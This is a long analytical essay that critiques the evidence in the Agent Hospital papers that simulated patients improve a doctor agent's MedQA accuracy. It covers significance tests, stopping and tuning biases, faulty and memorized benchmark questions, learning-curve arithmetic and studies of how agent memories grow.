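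The evidence that the simulated patients improve accuracy comes from the last of the four tests after practice began. Between 2,000 and 6,000 patients, the agent never did better than with the library alone. Averaged over all four tests, it got 65.5 questions right with GPT-4 and 58.25 with GPT-3.5, slightly fewer than with the library alone.

The patients' small contribution isn't surprising, because exam questions about the lungs also cover pulmonary embolism, lung cancer and other conditions outside the eight simulated diseases. A rule for telling a cold from bronchitis is of little use for those conditions.

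The library and the rules may help with some of the same questions, so the gain credited to each could change somewhat if the agent received the rules first. The table that compares them also lists an accuracy of 79.39%, which is not a possible score on 72 questions (the nearest are 79.17% and 80.56%). The paper's text gives 76.39%, or 55 correct answers, so the table very likely contains a typo.

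### The limits of 72 questions

A score on 72 questions only estimates how the agent would do on other questions of the same kind. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a proportion measured on a small sample. For 67 correct answers out of 72, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 97%. For 62, it runs from about 76% to 92%, so the ranges overlap a good deal.

Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because the agent answered the same 72 questions each time. A paired test makes use of this and looks only at the questions on which the result changed. Let $b$ be the number that went from wrong to right and $c$ the number that went from right to wrong. If practice made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For $b > c$, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual one is then

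$$p = 2\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05. For GPT-4, the published totals give only the difference, $b - c = 5$. At best, five questions improved and none got worse, which gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$. With six improvements and one new mistake, $p$ rises to 0.125. So the improvement with GPT-4 can't be significant, however many answers changed.

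GPT-3.5's total gain of eight questions is more convincing. Its $p$ is 0.008 at best, and it stays below 0.05 if no more than two answers changed from right to wrong. But six of those eight questions came with the library. For the patients' own contribution, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.5 with GPT-3.5 and 1 with GPT-4, so these results are no evidence that the patients improve accuracy.

This doesn't prove the patients were useless. A true gain of three percentage points would be worth having, but it would amount to only about two questions on this test, compared with about 38 on the full set of 1,273.

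The decision about when to stop also favours a good result. Li and colleagues stopped the practice at 8,000 patients because the agent had by then outscored every method they compared it with. Suppose that practice has stopped helping, but each test has a one-in-four chance of beating the other methods by luck. The probability that at least one of four tests does so is $1 - 0.75^4$, or 68%, and the curve would end on that test. For both models, the last score is the highest. Fixing the number of patients in advance would have avoided this bias, as would continuing to 16,000 and publishing the whole curve.

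The retrieval settings, which control how many cases and rules the program adds to each prompt, have a similar problem. In the first version, Li and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 but did not name a separate set of questions for choosing among them. In the third, they chose the settings from a chart of accuracy "on the whole MedQA dataset". If that means the test questions, as seems likely, they tuned the method on the same questions they used to evaluate it. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) lists about 1,300 MedQA validation questions, which are set aside for choosing settings like these. Li and colleagues could have used those instead.

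Tuning on the test questions probably doesn't inflate the score by much. If luck moved the score of each setting by about 0.4 points, the best of ten equally good settings would look 0.6 points better than it is, on average. That would hardly matter for a gain of ten points, but some of the differences in the third version are about that size.

### The full exam in the third version

The third version uses the full MedQA test, which removes most of the uncertainty from using only 72 questions. It also compares MedAgent-Zero with Medprompt, a prompting method that uses no simulated patients. Medprompt shows the model similar questions with worked answers and takes a vote over several attempts.

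| Base model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Medprompt | MedAgent-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.29% | 64.02% | 73.76% | 74.31% |
| GPT-4 | 78.16% | 83.11% | 89.47% | 89.71% |
| GPT-4o | 88.22% | 90.42% | 91.52% | 92.22% |
| o1-preview | 95.05% | not reported | 95.36% | 96.15% |

MedAgent-Zero scores highest with every base model. It leads direct answering by a wide margin with the older models, but it leads Medprompt by between three and ten questions out of 1,273. With GPT-4o, the lead over Medprompt is nine questions, which would be statistically significant only if there were at most 17 questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. Each method got about 100 questions wrong, so there were probably more than 17 such questions.

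The agent scored higher than Medprompt with all four models, and it did so without MedQA's training questions, from which Medprompt normally takes its examples. Matching an established method with machine-generated material is useful for anyone who lacks labelled data. When Li and colleagues added the MedQA training questions to the case library, accuracy rose by a further 2.5 points with GPT-3.5 and 0.6 with GPT-4o, but stayed the same with o1-preview.

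#### Practice or a newer model

MedAgent-Zero's gain over a direct answer shrinks as the base model improves, from 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to 11.6 with GPT-4, 4 with GPT-4o and 1.1 with o1-preview. This is partly because better models make fewer errors to correct. But MedAgent-Zero also removes a smaller share of the errors with the newest models, 34% with GPT-4o and 22% with o1-preview, compared with 38% with GPT-3.5 and 53% with GPT-4.

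Replacing the base model raised accuracy more than practice on simulated patients did. When the models answer directly, GPT-4o scores ten points higher than GPT-4, and o1-preview scores almost seven points higher than GPT-4o. Even without any practice, o1-preview scores 2.8 points higher than GPT-4o with all its stored experience.

Li and colleagues point out, however, that GPT-4 with MedAgent-Zero beats GPT-4o by 1.5 points when GPT-4o answers directly. With chain of thought, GPT-4o reaches 90.42% and moves ahead again. Adding one instruction to the newer model helped more than the simulation, which used up to 20,000 patients in each of 21 departments, or about 420,000 in all.

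The gain also depends on the model's starting score. Liévin and colleagues list a GPT-4 score of 86.1% on MedQA, taken from other researchers, which is eight points higher than the direct-answer score in the third version. With 86.1% as the starting score, MedAgent-Zero adds 3.6 points instead of 11.6. The two GPT-4 scores may differ because of different prompts, different releases of the model, or both.

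#### The part due to patients

The third version makes it harder to isolate the patients' contribution. Li and colleagues again removed the case library and the rules one at a time, and found that the agent needs both for its best score, with the rules perhaps helping more. But the case library now mixes patients with questions from medical documents, so removing a store doesn't separate the effect of the patients from that of the documents. Comparing an agent that had only read with one that had also treated patients would have measured directly what the patients added.

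Li and colleagues compare three methods in eight departments, only some of which have simulated patients, and MedAgent-Zero beats both chain of thought and Medprompt in all eight. In the departments without patients, its lead must come from reading or from the way the program assembles its prompts. Whichever it is presumably helps in the other departments too, and how much the patients add beyond that is unknown.

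GPT-4 derived the list of departments from MedQA's test questions. The list contained no answers, but it ensured that every subject on the test had an agent with its own library, an advantage that the competing methods lacked. Sorting the roughly 10,000 training questions would have produced much the same list without using the test.

#### The respiratory trend line

The chart of the long respiratory run also shows, as red dots, the agent's accuracy on MedQA questions about respiratory diseases at various points in the run. Li and colleagues drew a trend curve through the dots. They conclude that exam accuracy generally rises with accuracy on simulated patients, and they call this result preliminary.

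The dots must scatter considerably. If the test questions were spread evenly over the 32 departments, each would have about 40, and the first version reports 72 respiratory questions. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about nine percentage points with 40 questions and seven with 72. Repeating the same questions makes the dots more comparable, but the wrong answers still come from only a handful of questions.

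Anything that changed during the run could also raise both kinds of accuracy at once, including the suspected update to OpenAI's model at around 30,000 patients and any reading the agent did. To attribute a rising curve to the patients, Li and colleagues would need a second agent that read the same documents over the same weeks but treated no patients.

### MedQA in 2026

MedQA has become too easy to separate the best models. In April 2026, o1 led Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), an independent leaderboard, with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and much newer models have not overtaken it. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that nearly all new models score close to the maximum, and no longer runs it on new releases.

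None of these models had treated simulated patients before answering. The third version of *Agent Hospital* reports a top score of 96.15%, for o1-preview with MedAgent-Zero, which is about the same as their scores, given a margin of error of about one point on each side.

The leaderboard is also a check on the third version's starting points. Vals AI measured 58.47% for GPT-3.5 and 88.16% for GPT-4o, almost exactly what Li and colleagues found for direct answers. For o1-preview it measured 93.01%, two points lower than their figure. The question sets differ, since Vals AI drew 2,000 questions from MedQA and the US test set has only 1,273. Still, the two-point difference is larger than the 1.1 points that practice added to o1-preview's score.

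Small models have also caught up. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran 14 models on the full test set. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both scored 94.66%. Qwen 3.5 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that a hospital could run on its own computers, scored 91.91%. That is within half a point of GPT-4o with MedAgent-Zero and two points above GPT-4 with MedAgent-Zero.

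Twelve of these models formed the main comparison, and all twelve correctly answered the same 668 of the 1,273 questions, so those questions cannot show which current model is better. Improvements have to come from the other 605, where the quality of the questions matters more.

#### Faulty questions

Several groups have found MedQA questions that nobody could answer reliably. A practising physician who reviewed samples from four medical benchmarks for *Medmarks* (2026) found a MedQA question that asks about an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but doesn't include it. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar question, found by medical students, about a 60-year-old man with a rare skin disease. The question omits the picture needed to identify the disease.

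In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's researchers had clinicians review the US part of MedQA. The clinicians answered each question and noted whether any information was missing before they saw the official answer and decided whether they agreed with it. This order matters because a person who already knows the answer may not notice that the question lacks something. The researchers then recalculated their model's accuracy without the questions the clinicians had flagged.

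Clinicians often disagree with the answer key on the hardest questions. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. They agreed with the key on only 51% to 59% of the questions. Some of the disagreements are surely the clinicians' mistakes, since the questions were chosen to be difficult and many of the clinicians were general practitioners in the UK, where guidelines differ from those in the United States. But if trained doctors disagree with the key this often, a model's disagreement with it on such questions is weak evidence of poor medical knowledge.

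An example published by Vals AI shows how this can happen. A 71-year-old woman has been tired for eight months, and her level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in the blood, is 100 units per litre. The correct answer is a further test that shows whether a raised level comes from the liver. Many laboratories would call 100 normal, and the question gives no reference range. One model treated it as normal and chose another answer.

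Nananukul and Kejriwal found 12 MedQA questions that all twelve models in their main comparison got wrong. They found 107 such questions across four benchmarks, and at least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of them. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model that they used to check the answer keys, judged the key's answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. No clinician confirmed this, and models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake.

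MedAgent-Zero got 49 questions wrong with o1-preview, compared with 63 for o1-preview alone. If 3% of the test questions were faulty, those 38 questions could account for most of the remaining errors. On a faulty question, changing a wrong answer to one marked correct means guessing what the answer key contains. With a list of the questions on which practice changed the result, a doctor could check in an afternoon how many of the 14 extra correct answers were on sound questions.

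#### Answer options and memory

Each MedQA question comes with four possible answers, and models score much higher when they can see them. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same questions with and without the options. Without them, average accuracy on MedQA and two similar benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the free-text answers, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its grades agreed with 49.

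This drop overstates how much the models depend on the options, because some questions make no sense without them. One MedQA question describes a woman with a genetic disease that can lead to several vitamin deficiencies, and asks which statement about a complication is most likely true. Slow blood clotting is the only option that fits, but without the options, night blindness would be an equally good answer, and a grader who follows the key would mark it wrong. A fairer test would include only questions that have one clear answer without the options.

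Multiple-choice options give a model information that a clinic does not. In one case from the third version of *Agent Hospital*, chain of thought and Medprompt both diagnosed subdural hematoma, a bleed between the skull and the brain, and recommended surgery, but none of the options fitted that plan. A student would take this as a sign that the diagnosis was wrong. The doctor agent retrieved similar cases, diagnosed vascular dementia and correctly chose cognitive training. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of stored experience, and it may be one. But their agent had also practised with lists of candidate answers, so neither its training nor its exam required it to come up with a diagnosis unaided.

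Other changes to the questions can also lower scores. Vals AI inserted racial stereotypes irrelevant to the correct answer, such as a remark that a patient seems hostile or distrustful. No model did better with these additions, and some did worse. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which researchers turned MedQA cases into consultations that reveal the facts step by step, and diagnostic accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level. On MedBullets, a newer set of questions in the same style, posted since April 2022, every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower than on MedQA.

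Models may score well on MedQA partly because they memorized its questions, which have been public since 2020. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which they may have memorized or inferred from distinctive options. Accuracy was 88.4% on the questions that a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Part of this gap may arise because easier questions are also easier to reconstruct, so memorization explains at most a modest part of the scores.

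For Agent Hospital, any test questions the base model memorized in training mainly affect the starting score. The same model answers with and without the stored experience, so memorization raises both scores. It could also inflate the gain if the language model that wrote the exam-style questions in the case library had seen MedQA during its training. Some of those questions may then be close copies of test questions, and retrieval would find exactly those when the agent takes the exam. Searching the library for near-duplicates of the 1,273 test questions would easily show whether this happened.

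### The "human expert" score of 87%

The first version compares the doctor agent with a human expert score of 87% on MedQA, taken from Liévin and colleagues. Their tables list this score alongside a passing score of 60.0%. The tables don't give a margin of error or the number of doctors, and refer to an appendix for the human results. Nananukul and Kejriwal use the same 87% in 2026, also from earlier work. The same figure has thus been the standard for "expert level" for years, and none of these comparisons tested a new group of doctors on the questions the models answered.

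Even if the figure is accurate, it is for all of MedQA, whereas the first version tested the agent on 72 respiratory questions. Those appear to be easier than average. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 got 73.6% of them right, compared with 64.0% on the full test in the third version. Doctors would probably score higher on them too.

The agent's lead over the experts is uncertain. The interval for its best score, 85% to 97%, includes the experts' score of 87%. That score equals 62.6 of the 72 questions, and GPT-4 was less than one question below it before the agent had treated any patients.

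*MedXpertQA* (2025), a harder exam for language models, allows a better comparison with humans because its human scores come from recorded answers to its own questions. It also leaves more room for improvement. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 84.4% on MedQA and 30.4% on the text questions of MedXpertQA, while o1 scored 96.0% and 44.7%. Newer models have probably scored higher since. A curve of accuracy against patients treated on an exam like this, with the questions and the number of patients fixed beforehand, would be far more informative than another one on MedQA.

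## Why such curves rise fast and then flatten

Accuracy in Agent Hospital rises steeply at first and then slowly. Any program that only stores and retrieves examples should produce a curve of this shape, because the more examples it has stored, the less likely the next one is to add anything new. Simple calculations show roughly how soon the gains shrink and what limits the final accuracy.

### The learning-curve formula

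Researchers often describe improvement with practice by a power law with a ceiling:

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = A - b\,n^{-c}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $A$ is the ceiling, which accuracy approaches but never reaches. The gap between the ceiling and the accuracy after a single example is $b$, since $1^{-c} = 1$. The exponent $c$ sets how fast the gap closes, because doubling $n$ multiplies the gap by $2^{-c}$. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples when $c = 0.5$ and 32 times as many when $c = 0.2$.

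Two invented agents show the difference. Both have a ceiling of 95% and start 60 points below it.

| Patients treated | Accuracy with $c = 0.5$ | Accuracy with $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 89.0% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| 10,000 | 94.4% | 85.5% |
| 50,000 | 94.7% | 88.1% |

On an ordinary plot, both curves look nearly flat by the end, but the slower agent is still seven points below its ceiling. So a curve can look flat long before the agent has learned all it can.

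The ceiling is also hard to estimate from part of a curve. Suppose an agent's accuracy is 90% after 2,000 patients and 93% after 20,000. A curve with a ceiling of 95% and $c \approx 0.40$ passes through both points, and so does one with a ceiling of 100% and $c \approx 0.15$. Between those points, the two curves differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Segment accuracy over 1,000 patients has a margin of error of about 1.7 points at this level, so plotting it could not show which curve is right. Even at 200,000 patients, the curves would be only 0.9 points apart, at 94.2% and 95.1%.

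The formula is a convenient description, and a given agent may not follow it. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robot learning, hypothesizes a similar relationship, in which error falls towards a floor that depends on the task. Its horizontal axis is "effective" experience, which weights each past experience by how useful it still is in a new situation. A curve plotted against the number of patients treated counts every patient equally, even one nearly identical to the patient before.

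### Agent Hospital's "scaling laws"

The third version of *Agent Hospital* presents its curves as scaling laws and cites a paper by Kaplan and colleagues on training language models. Li and colleagues draw dotted trend curves through their results but print no equation, so readers can't look up a ceiling or an exponent, or check a prediction for the next 20,000 patients.

Scaling laws for model training are equations with fitted numbers. A common form is

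$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \frac{k_1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{k_2}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text. The loss $L$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that actually comes next. Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs and use them to predict the loss of larger ones. These laws don't cover MedAgent-Zero, in which only the two stores grow while $N$ and $D$ stay fixed.

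Accuracy is also awkward to fit, because it can't exceed 100%. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of agents whose models do undergo further training, found that a simple power law fitted raw success rates poorly but fitted the negative logarithm of the success rate well. On that scale, going from 90% to 95% roughly halves the value. The paper reports its exponents with margins of error (the largest is 0.41 ± 0.03 for one model) and repeats the fit in a second domain. *The Curse of Precision* (2026), a study of robots that learn to handle objects, fits the failure rate as a function of the amount of data on three tasks and tabulates the parameters and quality of each fit. Li and colleagues could have published a similar table from the data they already had.

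*FLEX* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same Tsinghua institute, does claim a scaling law for stored experience. Its method also keeps the base model frozen while a library of written lessons grows. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 81.2% to 94.2% as the library went from 1,001 to 1,904 items. If the error rate follows a power law, those two points imply an exponent of about 1.8, which is very steep. But the library less than doubled, and over such a short range a power law, an exponential and a straight line are hard to tell apart. The lessons also came from the same questions used to measure accuracy, so part of the rise may be recall. *FLEX* does report gains on other tests, such as from 40% to 63% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it's hard to infer the shape of the curve from a before-and-after comparison.

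### How soon the library covers every disease

The steep early rise has a simple explanation. Suppose a department treats eight equally common diseases, as in the first version of Agent Hospital, and the program retrieves three stored cases per question. The program can find three relevant cases only if the library has at least three patients with the disease. After 50 stored cases, the probability of that for any given disease is

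$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{50}{i}\left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^i\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{50-i} \approx 0.96$$

The probability that all eight diseases have at least three cases is lower, about 70%. After 100 stored cases it is above 99%.

These are stored cases, and MedAgent-Zero stores a case only if the agent answered correctly. An agent that is right 40% of the time must therefore treat about 125 patients to store 50. Differences in accuracy between diseases matter more. If the agent recognises influenza B only one time in ten, an average of one patient in 80 adds an influenza B case to the library, and it takes about 520 patients to reach a 96% chance of having at least three. The library therefore grows most slowly for the diseases on which the agent needs the most help. The rule base partly compensates, because it grows from wrong answers. That may be one reason why, in the first version,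 practice with either store alone gave lower test accuracy than practice with both.

Even with this correction, every disease should have its three cases within several hundred patients. In the third version, a department with 16 equally common diseases would need only about 100 stored cases for the same 96% chance. But accuracy there kept rising fast for about 2,000 patients. Li and colleagues' pilot experiments also suggested that an agent needs hundreds of patients per disease, so a few examples of each are evidently not enough.

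The likely reason is that patients with the same disease differ. Once a disease is in the library, further cases help mainly by making the nearest stored case more like the new patient. If patients vary at random along $d$ independent features, the typical distance to the nearest of $n$ stored cases shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes twice as many cases with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten. This would produce a curve that rises quickly while the library is gaining new diseases and then keeps rising slowly as more cases are added.

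Unequal disease frequencies slow the curve further. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "memory scaling law" in which performance rises with relevant experience until either the size of the store or the amount the agent can read per question becomes the limit. Part of it is a coverage calculation. If the $i$-th most common kind of problem has a frequency proportional to $i^{-s}$, with $s$ above 1, and the store holds the $K$ most common kinds, then the share of problems it doesn't cover is

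$$\epsilon(K) \propto K^{-(s-1)}$$

With $s = 1.5$, halving the uncovered share requires a store four times as large. The proposed law still needs testing, but the arithmetic shows how a long tail of uncommon problems can produce a power law. The first version of Agent Hospital has no such tail because its eight diseases are equally common. The chance that one of them is still missing from the stream of patients falls exponentially, so this part of the learning ends early. A curve from a balanced simulation should therefore flatten sooner than one from a clinic with the usual mix of common and rare diseases.

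### Many cases from one description

Li and colleagues write in the first version of their paper that experience from simulated patients "can be accumulated infinitely". Records can be added without limit, but they may eventually stop adding new information, because about 1,250 practice patients share each disease description.

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples whose members resemble one another. If any two cases have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth as much as

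$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody has published the correlation between Agent Hospital's patients, so the value used here, 0.1, is an assumption. With it, 1,250 cases are worth 9.9 independent cases. However many more patients the generator writes, the number can't rise above $1/\rho$, which is ten.

| Cases of one disease | Worth if $\rho = 0.01$ | Worth if $\rho = 0.1$ | Worth if $\rho = 0.3$ |
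|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,250 | 92.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation, but in all three columns the 1,250 patients are worth fewer than 100. Strictly, the formula applies only to estimating an average, such as how often patients with shingles have a fever. Retrieval doesn't average, and it can benefit greatly from near-copies of the current patient, so the formula understates the library's value for patients from the same generator. The formula is a better guide for patients from elsewhere.

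Adding descriptions of a disease would help far more than adding patients. If the 1,250 patients came from ten unrelated descriptions, 125 from each, and the correlation within each group were still 0.1, they would be worth about 93 independent cases instead of ten. Using several textbooks, or encyclopedias from several countries, would therefore be an easy improvement.

### Rare diseases

Simulation has a real advantage with rare diseases. Take a disease that accounts for one visit in 10,000. A doctor who sees 10,000 patients meets it at least once with probability

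$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, more than a third of doctors who each see 10,000 patients would never see a case. Only 8% would see at least three, the number needed to fill the three places in the agent's prompt. A doctor would need to see about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. In a balanced simulation with eight diseases, 10,000 patients include 1,250 cases of each. If the rare disease were one of the eight, the agent would see as many cases of it in that run as a doctor would see, on average, in 12.5 million patients.

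Agent Hospital doesn't use this advantage, because Li and colleagues chose common diseases. A generator could easily add rare ones, but any error in the description would be repeated in all 1,250 cases, and experts often know less about rare diseases.

A balanced simulation also leaves out how common each disease is. Suppose a common disease accounts for one clinic visit in ten, a rare disease that resembles it accounts for one in 10,000, and a certain finding is ten times as frequent in the rare disease. If both diseases are equally frequent in the simulation, a simulated patient with the finding is ten times as likely to have the rare one. In the clinic, a patient with the finding is still 100 times as likely to have the common disease, because that disease is 1,000 times as frequent. An agent that relied on the mix of diseases in its library would diagnose the rare disease far too often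 in the clinic. Its accuracy on simulated patients would not suffer, because the test set has the same balance. The base model may have learned in training which disease is more common, but three retrieved cases of the rare one would push its answer toward the rare disease.

### What sets the ceiling

Some errors remain even with an unlimited library of stored patients. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that a program which copies the answer of the nearest stored example, given unlimited examples, makes at most about twice as many errors as the best possible method. Even the best possible method makes errors when the records don't contain the answer. For example, if two diseases produce the same symptoms and test results, storing more patients won't help the program tell them apart.

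A doctor agent's base model interprets the retrieved cases rather than just copying them, and some models do this better than others. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave three frozen models the same kind of memory and the same practice on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. After ten rounds, agents that could look up their own earlier attempts completed more held-out tasks than standard agents without such a memory: 41.6% against 29.3% with Llama-4-Scout, 84.4% against 70.4% with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 96.0% against 72.7% with Gemma-4-31B. Even with memory, the Llama agent completed far fewer tasks than the other two models did without it.

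Memory may even hurt the best models. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that memory helped models of middling ability and lowered the scores of the strongest. It tested five models once each, so the pattern could be partly chance. But the pattern fits the results on MedQA, where practice helped o1-preview much less than GPT-3.5.

#### The few items that fit into a prompt

The third version did best with three cases and four rules in the prompt, however large the stores had become. A library of 20,000 cases can therefore improve an answer only by supplying a better three. Wang and colleagues found a similar optimum with Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

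| Past attempts retrieved | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 46.0% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 91.3% | 48.7% |

With one attempt, the agent depends too much on a single example, and with ten, the later ones are probably less relevant and distract it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

Longer prompts don't remove the limit. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, ran an agent through a sequence of crafting tasks and put its entire memory into every prompt. Its success rate on a fixed test was 4% to 8% for the first 2,000 tasks and zero from task 2,250 onward. By then the memory had grown from about 259,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 291,000, which exceeded the model's input limit of 272,000, so the model's interface rejected the prompts.

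A larger store does not always improve retrieval. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) describes a GPT-3.5 agent whose success rate rose from 44.4% without memory to 48.0% with 50 stored experiences, but dipped to 43.2% at 30. The agent had just stored experiences from a cluster of very similar tasks, and these sometimes displaced the best item from the two it could retrieve. Changing the number of retrieved items brought the rate back to 46.8%. A dip like the one in Agent Hospital's cardiology curve could therefore come from a run of similar patients, even if every stored rule were correct.

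*Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) approaches the same problem by grouping similar memories and keeping a smaller set. As the set grew, the retrieved memories became more similar to the question, but the agent did best with a medium-sized set. Similarity to the question is therefore an imperfect guide to a memory's usefulness, and it is the only criterion MedAgent-Zero uses to rank its stored cases.

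#### Wrong records and bad rules

Errors in the generated records limit accuracy in a way that depends on whether they are independent. Suppose 5% of stored cases have a wrong diagnosis, and the agent follows the majority of the three it retrieves. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007$$

So the vote removes most of the errors. But if the errors come from a faulty description, all the cases of that type are wrong together, and the agent is wrong 5% of the time however many cases it retrieves. Adding patients doesn't help, because they contain the same fault. The fault lowers the maximum accuracy on real patients, but not on simulated patients whose answer key contains the same fault.

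Bad rules may do more damage, since one rule can apply to many patients. Wang and colleagues compared agents that wrote guidance for the current task and then discarded it with agents that stored it for later. Discarding was better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. They suspect a loop they call error reproduction, in which a mistaken rule leads to mistaken actions, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent derives the same rule from the record, even if the original rule has been deleted. Their evidence for this loop is weaker than their evidence against storing rules. In most settings, rules that descended from harmful ones were more often harmful, but difficult tasks could also explain that.

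Correct rules can help a great deal. In another of their experiments, GPT-5.5 wrote correct and incorrect versions of the same rules, and an agent attempted 30 tasks with each. It completed 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The correct rules therefore added five completed tasks. The incorrect ones lost only one, which could easily be chance.

MedAgent-Zero has some protection against the loop. Its agents see the correct answer when they write a rule, and a wrong answer never enters the case library. But in the first version, a stored case includes the agent's reasoning as well as its answer. If an agent reaches the right diagnosis for a bad reason, it will store that reason, and the program will later present it as an example to follow.

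### What happens as a memory grows

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much the choice of what to store matters. One of their three agents writes computer code to answer questions about hospital records. It used GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 stored examples and worked through 2,392 questions, with four retrieved examples for each. Only the policy for storing new examples differed:

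| What the agent stored | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 100 |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Answers that matched the correct one | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| The same, with regular deletion of little-used and unhelpful records | 42.9% | 248 |

The agent that stored everything had by far the most experience and the lowest accuracy. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience following. When a retrieved question closely resembles the current one, the agent's answer closely resembles the stored answer, even if that answer was wrong. Wrong answers then produce more wrong answers, which also go into the memory. To measure the effect of such errors, they compared a driving agent with a version whose stored outputs were replaced with correct ones. The performance gap widened over time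 when the agent stored everything. Storing everything made little difference to their third agent, which detects network attacks. It scored 60.0%, compared with 60.3% when it stored nothing new.

MedAgent-Zero follows the policy in the table's fourth row, which is possible because it has an answer key. An agent that had to judge its own answers would be closer to the second or third row, and its curve might flatten much earlier or even fall.

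The last row is just as relevant to the patients-treated curve. The agent with 248 records did better than the one with 1,012, so three-quarters of the stored experience was unnecessary or harmful. Records were chosen for deletion by using correct answers to check which ones had helped. When a language model rated the records instead, the same deletion policy lowered accuracy slightly, from 31.4% to 29.5%.

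*MedMemoryBench* (2026) also describes cases in which more memory leads to worse performance, which it calls memory saturation. It reports this in health assistants in actual use, where many similar entries pile up. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, concludes that unrestricted memory growth harms agents because errors spread through the memory.

But such curves don't always flatten. *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (2026) reports on agents that operate websites and apps. On Amazon tasks, their success rate rose from 19.5% with 500 stored attempts to 31.7% with 1,000 and 63.4% with 8,000. The gain was 11 or 12 points per doubling, with no sign of flattening. The percentages match 8, 13 and 26 successes out of 41, so the test was probably small, but a rise from 8 to 26 is hard to attribute to chance. These agents started with a low score and had much left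 to learn, whereas Agent Hospital's agents were above 90% within a few thousand patients.

Sometimes a dip is temporary. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) tested agents with 10% to 100% of a shared store of past attempts. Success on household tasks rose steadily with the size of the store. Success on web tasks dipped at half size, then reached 20.9% with the full store, compared with 18.2% without retrieval. The suggested reason is that a medium-sized store contains many attempts that look relevant but aren't, and too few that match.

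Gupta and colleagues tested whether the contents of a memory can be used to predict a fall in performance. They analysed 805 saved memories from 13 methods, and their measures included the average similarity between stored items. If crowding with similar items causes the decline, similarity should rise first. Similarity did not reliably predict the decline, although few of the runs allowed a proper comparison. In their own runs of 5,000 tasks, the performance of agents with a limited memory did not collapse, but each agent had only one run, so they could have missed a slow decline.

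Li and colleagues could cap Agent Hospital's case library, for example at 500 well-chosen cases per department, and test the agent again on the same held-out patients. If accuracy stayed at 95%, most of the 20,000 patients would have added nothing the agent needed. They already have the stored cases, so they would not need to generate new patients.

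## Controlled tests of accumulated experience

A doctor agent's score can rise during practice even when the agent learns nothing. Zhang recorded an example in MedEvoEval, a single-author preprint from June 2026. One doctor agent averaged 0.238 out of 1 on its first 200 simulated patients, 0.345 on the next 100, and 0.242 on the last 200. This agent had no access to its memory, so it could not use experience from earlier patients. Its score rose because Zhang had changed the kind of case in the middle of the run, and the agent did better on the new kind.

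Accuracy can also fall while an agent is learning. In another run, an agent with a growing memory scored 0.326 on the first 100 of 500 patients and 0.252 on the last 100. Without memory, its score on the same patients dropped from 0.318 to 0.231. The later cases were harder, and the memory may have helped a little.

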